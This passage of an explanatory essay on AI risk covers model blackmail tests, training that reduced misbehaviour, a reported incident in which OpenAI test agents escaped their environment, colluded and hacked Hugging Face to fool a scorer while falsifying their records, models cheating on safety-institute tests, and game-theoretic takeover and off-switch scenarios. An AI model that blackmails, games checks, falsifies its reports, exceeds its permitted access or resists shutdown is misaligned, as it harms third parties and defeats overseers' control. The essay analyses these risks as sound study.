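Another of Anthropic's results seems to count against the role-play reading. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the model were only playing a role, it should have been more willing to blackmail when it thought it was in a test. But this isn't decisive, because a model playing a character might also write that the situation is real, as the character would.

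Even if the objection is right and the models were only playing a part, a threat that a model writes in character still reaches a real person if a company has connected the model to a working email account, because the model plays the part by actually sending the email.

The role-play reading does, however, weaken these experiments as evidence that models seek power because they calculate that it would further their goals. A model that follows a plot may behave well or badly regardless of what it stands to gain. The reading also suggests giving models better characters to play as a remedy.

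### What better training changes

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 had misbehaved. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. They think this taught Claude how to talk to people but not how to behave when it had tools such as an email account, so it fell back on what it had learned from its pre-training text. They found less support for the idea that later training had rewarded bad behaviour, since misbehaviour fell further during that training.

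They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The sizes in the table are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Extra training | Size | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in situations much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
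| The same, with Claude giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect until they included the reasons for that behaviour. This fits the experiment with insecure code, where the reason for writing the code determined whether the model became hostile. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

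The advice is the most encouraging case because it was so unlike the tests. A person faced the dilemma, and Claude only had to discuss it. The model trained on this advice also did best in a separate, much broader audit, while training on test-like situations hadn't improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like situations risky because it removes the known symptom without doing much about the underlying problem. Anthropic had used it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

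So the developers changed how a model acted in situations they hadn't trained it on, which is what the weak design claim requires. But the models were from 2025, and the tests used invented dilemmas. The developers also found out which training had worked only after trying it and running an audit, and an audit covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

The blackmail rates of the 16 models tested in 2025 also suggest that design matters. Some models blackmailed in nearly every run and others hardly ever, which we wouldn't expect if every capable AI turned to blackmail whatever its developers did. Part of the difference probably comes from how the companies built and trained the models, although a weaker model may have failed to see the opportunity. But presumably nobody at Anthropic or Google wanted a model that blackmailed in 96 percent of runs, so a developer can miss its target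 by a long way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commentators agree on most of the facts but not on whether the agents had done what they were told.

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI had agents running on two of them, an unreleased research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. ExploitGym's creators suspected that a few of the problems had no solution. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that its models had concluded the same, and that this apparently led them to cheat. They behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of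 time and computing power to spend on it. This case corresponds to the bottom row of the table on rigging, where honest work gains nothing and any cheating that might go unnoticed is advantageous.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that the agents were trying to get the answers. In fact, they could already produce an answer to every problem, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until about a week later.

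LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incident. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", blamed OpenAI for building leaky test environments, and called such incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, also thinks that the agents cheated but didn't go rogue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan that the system had followed the goal it was set in an unexpected way. He saw no sign that it was secretly pursuing a different goal, though he spoke in July, before the investigators published their findings.

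Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and argues that journalists repeated a story that suits the industry because it makes the companies' products look powerful. He would emphasize OpenAI's failure to restrict the agents properly, and he points out that METR's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards worked. That gap matters for deciding how much to blame OpenAI, but it doesn't undermine what the investigators found about the agents' motives from studying about 1,300 transcripts.

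*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but still describes the episode as a misaligned AI going rogue. Both descriptions can be correct. Hinton's carbon dioxide machine also does exactly what it was asked, but the request left out most of what people care about. OpenAI has said it didn't intend the agents' behaviour, which is enough to make this a case of misalignment.

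Some of what the agents did is hard to describe as following orders. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. Several volunteered and ended their runs early. An agent that gives up its assigned problem to benefit other agents is no longer doing what it was asked. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer, but people would have relied on the same records.

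Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. No scale exists for measuring this, so the figure reflects how alarmed Cotra was rather than how likely a takeover is. The teamwork may also have a less dramatic explanation, as another case of a lesson applied too broadly. The agents may have learned to cooperate where it was useful and then done so where nobody wanted it. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with each other, and it found that unintended communication rose sharply during training.

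OpenAI's report on the incident left out the exact prompt. LeCun's reading is stronger if the prompt demanded success by any means, and very hard to defend if it told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone. Other evidence suggests that a clear rule might not have stopped the agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. It hadn't prompted any model to cheat, but all the leading models it tested tried to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

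Bengio told Nolan that recent models cheat, lie and scheme at far higher rates than their predecessors. Supporting this, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat too often for anyone to measure its abilities with confidence. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic's models have become substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models don't have to behave worse than older ones.

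LeCun is probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, which is the weak design claim applied to one case. The case gives less support to the strong version, because nobody at OpenAI built the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did ask for hacking, as defenders of the strong version could point out, but an apprentice locksmith who breaks into the examiner's office to change the marks has not done what the locksmith was teaching. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were trying to do. And a company that wants an agent to manage its email can't keep that agent in a sealed test environment.

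## Competition that nobody designed: jobs, firms and governments

An AI system can leave people worse off even when it works exactly as its makers intended. For example, a company may let its secretary go because an AI agent now manages its email. If companies across the economy make similar decisions, people could lose much of their income and eventually their influence, even if no AI system has that as a goal.

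### Replacing workers or helping them

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI developers focus too much on imitating people. Machines that imitate workers tend to replace them, while machines that *complement* workers let them do things they couldn't do before. Both kinds can raise output, but they have opposite effects on workers' bargaining power. A clinic whose software helps a nurse diagnose skin cancer still needs the nurse, who can bargain for higher pay. If the software makes the diagnosis alone, the gains go to whoever owns it. The "trap" is that people who lose economic bargaining power may also lose the political power to change the arrangement.

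Brynjolfsson also doubts that building machines to imitate human work creates the most value. If machines had taken over every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working for them, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most progress since then has come from doing new things.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make the argument more precise in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks to machines, which reduces labour's share of income. It also lowers costs, which makes the economy bigger. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines.

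A simplified example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. An economy produces 100 units of income from 100 equally valuable tasks, and people do 60 of them, so wages come to 60. Machines then take over ten of those tasks, and labour's share of income falls to 50 percent. If output rises to 130, wages rise to 65, although the owners of the machines gain far more. If output rises only to 110, wages fall to 55. Output has to reach 120 for wages to stay at 60. Workers are therefore most at risk from machines that are only slightly better than they are, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies.

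New tasks for workers can restore the demand for labour that automation removes. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks restored roughly all of it in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but only about half over the next thirty years.

Taxes affect which kind of machine a firm buys. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. If a worker would do a job for $40,000 before tax and a machine would do it for $44,000, those rates bring the firm's cost to $50,000 for the worker and $46,200 for the machine. The firm therefore buys the machine, even though it uses $4,000 more in resources. If both rates were 15 percent, the firm would keep the worker.

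Whether AI replaces people is therefore a design choice, but mostly buyers and investors make it, in response to prices that governments can change. Barnett and colleagues, who called the choice between assisting and replacing workers a false one, would answer that replacement will prevail because it will be much cheaper. They have a point about the long run, since a machine that cost $4,000 instead of $44,000 would need a 900 percent tax to cost as much as an untaxed worker. Taxes matter most while people and machines cost about the same, so governments have more influence over the outcome now than they will later.

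### What the labour figures can and can't tell

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, so it may include layoffs by firms that hired too many people and prefer to blame AI, and it misses firms that quietly stop hiring beginners. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, so AI has created work too, at least while the building lasts. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

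Labour's share of income looks more worrying. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts a fall like this when machines take over tasks. But the share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots were widely used, and soaring profits at chip companies would also lower it, even if no machine replaced a worker.

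The most dramatic change is in what AI agents can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index doesn't measure how clients use this ability. An animator might lose her job to an agent that can produce a good animation, or she might use it to take on twice as many clients, and the agent's score would be the same.

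To measure AI's effect on jobs, economists have to compare workers or firms that are alike except in their exposure to AI. National totals don't make that comparison, so they are consistent both with AI having barely begun to replace people and with AI having prevented a great deal of hiring that nobody counted.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People who lose income can also lose influence over how society is run. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they couldn't function without them. People have some explicit control through voting and what they buy. They also have influence because institutions need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could take away this second kind of influence without any system malfunctioning.

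Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to make those things. As AI does more of the work, wages account for less of the spending, and firms make more of what other buyers want. Those buyers might be a small number of owners, or other automated firms that need chips and electricity.

Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write stories, decide who sees them and keep people company. Stories and customs may then spread because they hold attention or bring in revenue, whether or not they are good for anybody. People who get their news and much of their companionship from machines may also find it harder to notice that they are losing influence, or to organise against it.

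A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight for it. Even a dictator has to worry about strikes and about soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and had automated its offices and police would have much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil, where rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes often neglect the citizens.

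These institutions may fail to correct one another. For instance, voters could tax the AI companies and give everybody an income, but the companies would have plenty of money for lobbying, and AI would write much of what the voters read. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a loss of influence in one area to speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer reverse the process. Even if every AI involved did what the firm or ministry using it wanted, this would still be competition, because the institutions would gain influence that people lost.

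People could see all this coming and still fail to stop it. Suppose two rival insurers each earn 10 while human managers make the important decisions. If only one lets AI decide, it moves faster and earns 14, while its rival earns 4. If both do, neither has an advantage and each earns 8. Each firm earns more by handing over whatever the other does (14 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 4), so both hand over and end up with 8 instead of the original 10. A fine of 5 for handing over would change this, since a firm that did so would then get 9 instead of 10, or 3 instead of 4.

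A government can impose such a fine on insurers, but no one can reliably impose one on governments, which face the same choice about their armies. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" thinks this pressure applies generally. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, roon writes that organisations converge on bringing the machine future about faster "and giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal. This resembles Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems, except that competition here selects among firms and countries.

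The comparison with oil also provides evidence against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of the revenue. So a state can keep serving people whose taxes it could do without, if they secured their rights beforehand. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders, and AI might remove that need as well.

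### The case that adoption will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more reassuring forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life but took decades to do it. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Hospitals and banks have more reason to move slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

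Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. They argue that what a system can do in the world depends largely on what people allow it to do, and that people can limit this with permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

They don't think competition always rewards the reckless, because a firm that can't control its AI will make costly mistakes. In the driverless car industry, the cautious company Waymo is still operating, whereas Uber and Cruise gave up on their robotaxis after serious accidents. In the example of the two insurers, blunders that cost 5 on average would have the same effect as the fine. This is a good reply to Kulveit and colleagues as long as AI makes such blunders. As AI becomes more reliable, the cost of handing over falls, and the original problem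 returns.

Adoption still looks fairly normal in most of the economy. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in the same Fortune article. Adoption looks very different inside the companies that make AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. An AI company can adopt its own model the day training ends, without waiting for a hospital board to approve it or an architect to redesign a factory.

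The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario and is Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponent, replied that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn most assumptions about what AI can't do. If that happens, slow adoption elsewhere won't do much to hold AI back; otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the pace. A slow process would leave time to pass laws, but it can still end with people having little influence, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the process being fast.

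### Authority given up by choice

Institutions may also give AI authority because people believe that AI will use it better than humans would, or that nobody can stop AI from getting it. In November 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued publicly about this idea, which they call "handover".

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is an essay based on a Harvard lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who was giving his personal views and not the company's. Ball says the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly runs companies and governments. He says most people don't agree that this would be good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball rejects that intuition. He argues that if the people who hold it had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted much more joblessness than there is (The Harvard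 Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).

That is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't show where the process will end. Ball also concedes that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go. His optimism therefore depends on a prediction about competition between firms, the subject on which Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

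Some of the people Ball was describing are resigned to handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a developer at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a kind one, to rule over people permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it was too late to prevent its arrival. Others would welcome handover. Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, as long as people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anybody could establish this, and when most of humanity would get the chance to consent.

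Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a different view of what is inevitable. He thinks people would almost certainly lose control of certain AI systems if they built them, but that they can still choose not to. He was responding to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, produced with Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are, or of AI that improves itself without any constraint. But he called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe, according to *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (IANS, 2026).

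This position is harder to hold because Wang works for Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to deliver superintelligence to everyone so that no one group has too much power. According to Giella, Zuckerberg has also asked all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improving AI. If his plan works, it could prevent a few people from dominating the rest. It does less to address Wang's worry, because people who can't control one superintelligent system won't find it easier to control a billion.

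On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Citing examples such as driverless cars, they argue that once evidence shows a machine does something more safely than people do, refusing to let it becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, including that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

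Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", as distinct from letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). Altman had used the same phrase about handover earlier that month (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei doesn't treat even the automation of tasks as inevitable. He said that companies may have to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and limit how independently AI builds its successors. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while doing nothing different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

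Commentators disagree about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz finds that it matches what Amodei has always said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Most of the remarks that Mills collected concern tasks, but one, from a 2024 essay, comes closer to government. In it, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He offered this as only one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

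The distinction between tasks and government is sound, but it may not hold up over time. A city council might let AI draft the budget one year, rank the bids for contracts the next, and the year after that decide which buildings to inspect and answer residents' complaints. Each step automates a task and probably improves the service. The councillors would still vote, but on the AI's summary of options the AI selected, and nobody would have decided to hand over the government of the city. According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar on a larger scale, where people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

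Delegating a task to an AI system doesn't have to mean losing control of it. A passenger who dislikes how a driverless car drives can get out and take a bus. A council that uses AI to write its budget can also go back to its old methods, but only while it still employs someone who knows how to write a budget.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would allow the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

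Altman and Brockman treat superintelligence as a choice, and say that they would rather never build it than lose humanity's control over its future. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe people losing control to systems that work as intended.

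OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For three fragments with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity.

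An inspector could calculate perplexity for every company's model on the same text. But perplexity doesn't compare a model with people, so somebody would still have to decide what score would put a model too far ahead of them. It also mainly reflects pre-training, so a company could keep its model's perplexity above the minimum and still make its agents much more capable through post-training, or run ten thousand of them together.

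In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because an agent had got out of a test environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI was in the same position as the insurer that holds back alone and earns 4, and it argues for shared rules because cautious companies shouldn't have to fall behind. But its proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

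Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because having to prove that safeguards work before each step could stop a company for years. But it accurately describes what the proposal currently forbids. Without a penalty, a company that expects its rivals to cheat still does better by cheating too.

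Mowshowitz doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and the only better alternative to handing over control that he knows of is not building it. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. But this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to get reports on how far AI companies have automated their own AI development. Such reports would at least make it possible to notice when a company had broken an agreement to hold back.

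## Whether different goals must lead to conflict

Even if some AI systems end up with goals that people don't share, and nobody manages to limit how capable they become, they might not fight anyone. Neighbours and countries want different things, but they usually trade, go to court or leave each other alone. Scarcity is enough to make them compete, but competition becomes conflict only if at least one side expects more from fighting than from a deal.

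### Trade with a stronger partner

The theory of *comparative advantage* holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at every task. They can do this if each does more of the tasks for which it gives up less other output than the other party would. Economists use this theory to answer the worry that people would have nothing to sell to an AI that was better than they were at everything.

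Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI and a town both need computer programs and repaired machines. In a day the AI can write 100 programs or repair 20 machines, while the town can write 2 programs or repair 10 machines. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five programs for each repair it makes, while the town gives up only a fifth of a program. Both therefore benefit if the town trades repairs to the AI for anything between a fifth of a program and five programs each. For example, the town could spend the whole day on repairs and trade five of them to the AI for two programs each.

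| | AI's programs | AI's repairs | Town's programs | Town's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each spends half the day on each job | 50 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| They trade | 65 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this kind of trade could continue long after AI became better than people at every task. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers more efficiently than people could, but steering repair robots would use chip time that it could spend on primes. So it might hire people to do the maintenance and give them vaccine formulas in return, which would take it little chip time to produce.

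Whether an AI with different goals comes into conflict with people depends on what it is short of. It can copy itself, so it won't run out of time as a busy lawyer does, but it might run out of chips or electricity. An AI short of chips gains by hiring people, because they can live without advanced chips. But people need energy to live, and if a repairer's food, heating and light take 10 kilowatt-hours a day while a robot needs only 4 for the same work, an AI short of energy does better to use the robot. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

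Even when trade benefits both sides, it may not pay people enough to live on. An employer won't pay more for a job than it would cost to get it done another way. If a robot can do a repair for $1, including what its chips and electricity could have earned elsewhere, then a person who does ten repairs a day can't earn more than $10. According to the theory, the person is better off with the $10 than without it, but $10 may not buy a day's food, particularly if AI companies are also bidding for the farmland and electricity. Workers could therefore lose most of their income even if every transaction were voluntary.

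### When taking pays better than trading

The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and doesn't consider taking resources by force. In the example, trade gives the AI 15 extra programs a day. If it could write 40 extra programs a day by filling the town's land with computers, it would gain more by taking the land than by trading, unless taking it led to losses equivalent to more than 25 programs a day.

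*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them something. If people can punish theft, the AI trades with them. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI takes less to keep them from leaving. If they can do neither, a patient AI taxes them instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything produce little the next year.

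Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets each year from taxes. It prefers taxes when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, it taxes people when δ is at least two thirds. At 0.9, taxing for ever is worth 400 and plunder is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plunder 110. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires people to have no sanctions and no escape, and also requires the AI to be impatient.

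This is a good argument if the AI needs human workers. But the model assumes that the AI gets less after plundering people than it would have got by taxing them, so *s* is below *T*. If the AI could replace the people with machines that produced 60 a year, *s* would be 60 and plunder would be better at any level of patience. Thompson thinks the AI would still want human output because of comparative advantage, which has the limits already described. And an AI that ruled as what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat" would have won the competition for power, even if it kept its subjects healthy and productive.

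Another hope is that an AI with the whole solar system to exploit would leave Earth alone, since Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would still be giving up some energy. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but it doesn't follow that he would hand it over. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would surround the Sun with solar panels, and it would leave a gap for Earth only if it had some reason to.

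Yudkowsky is right that Earth's smallness isn't itself a reason to spare it. But Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a very weak reason would be enough if losing that light were the only drawback. An AI would let the light through if it valued a living Earth at more than that fraction of everything it could do with the Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be another drawback, because people left alone might build a rival AI.

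Taking over would also have to be worth its other drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that these would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that an AI able to do many things at once could pursue its goal directly while also seeking power. Both arguments assume that the AI is far more capable than humans. If the two sides are closer in strength, both would lose a lot by fighting, and the theory of war becomes relevant.

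### Why wars happen when a deal would be better

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so it is puzzling that rational leaders ever choose it. The political scientist James Fearon addressed this puzzle in his 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War".

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 10. By fighting, the stronger side expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and the weaker side expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 leaves the weaker side with more than 30, so both do better than they would by fighting. The range is 20 wide because the war would destroy 20. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whatever the odds, as long as war causes losses.

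A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be bad for the weaker side. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war over something worth 100, and each side lost 0.5 by fighting, the AI would expect to end up with 98.5 and humanity with 0.5. A peaceful settlement would then leave humanity with between 0.5 and 1.5, so people would avoid conflict but still lose almost everything they were competing for.

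Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and sets aside much stronger ones. A reader of the blog post of the same name that introduced the paper objected that this leaves out the disaster people fear, because "You can't negotiate with a hurricane". The theory does have this limit. But an AI would probably go through a period of moderate strength before it became much stronger than humanity, and what happened in that period could determine whether it ever did.

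Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. In the example, suppose the stronger side correctly believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, but the weaker side believes its own chance is 70 percent. They now expect 50 and 60 from fighting, a total of 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

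Goldstein thinks people and AIs are especially likely to disagree about each side's chance of winning a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. The AI might also analyse the same evidence very differently. Some people may assume that machines will always be docile, put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent, and so see no reason to negotiate.

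### A deal that neither side can trust

Fearon's second reason applies even when both sides know their odds of winning. They may both prefer a deal to a war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Changes in power often cause this *commitment problem*, and AI is becoming more powerful very quickly.

Suppose people and an AI dispute a prize that yields 100 a year for three years. Each side loses 10 if they fight a war, and the winner keeps everything from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 20 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. If people attack at once, they expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 and the AI expects 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 50. Both would do better by agreeing that people get 80 a year and the AI 20, which adds up to 240 for people and 60 for the AI.

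| Year | AI's chance of winning | What the deal still owes the AI | What the AI expects if it fights now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 80% | 20 | 70 |

The AI has a reason to keep the deal in the first year but to break it in the second, and people can foresee this. Offering to renegotiate every year wouldn't help. From the second year on, the AI can get 90 of the remaining 200 by fighting, so people can't count on more than 110. Even if the AI gave them the whole 100 in the first year, they could count on only 210 in total, which is less than the 230 they expect from attacking at once, so they attack. The AI can foresee this too, so it can't trust any promise by people to leave it alone.

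Peace is easier to maintain when power shifts gradually. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 20 to 30 and then 40 percent, people could get up to 250 from a series of yearly bargains, which would be better for them than attacking. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which also concludes that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual change in power but not a sudden one. He therefore recommends limiting how quickly AI improves, especially by preventing AI systems from improving themselves. Rival governments face the same problem when one of them is about to build superintelligence, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack.

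Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement would change who is stronger. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. An AI that let people install one would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it couldn't rely on whatever they had promised in return. The same problem arises with an AI's freedom to improve itself, because even a small concession would give the AI more power to demand the next one.

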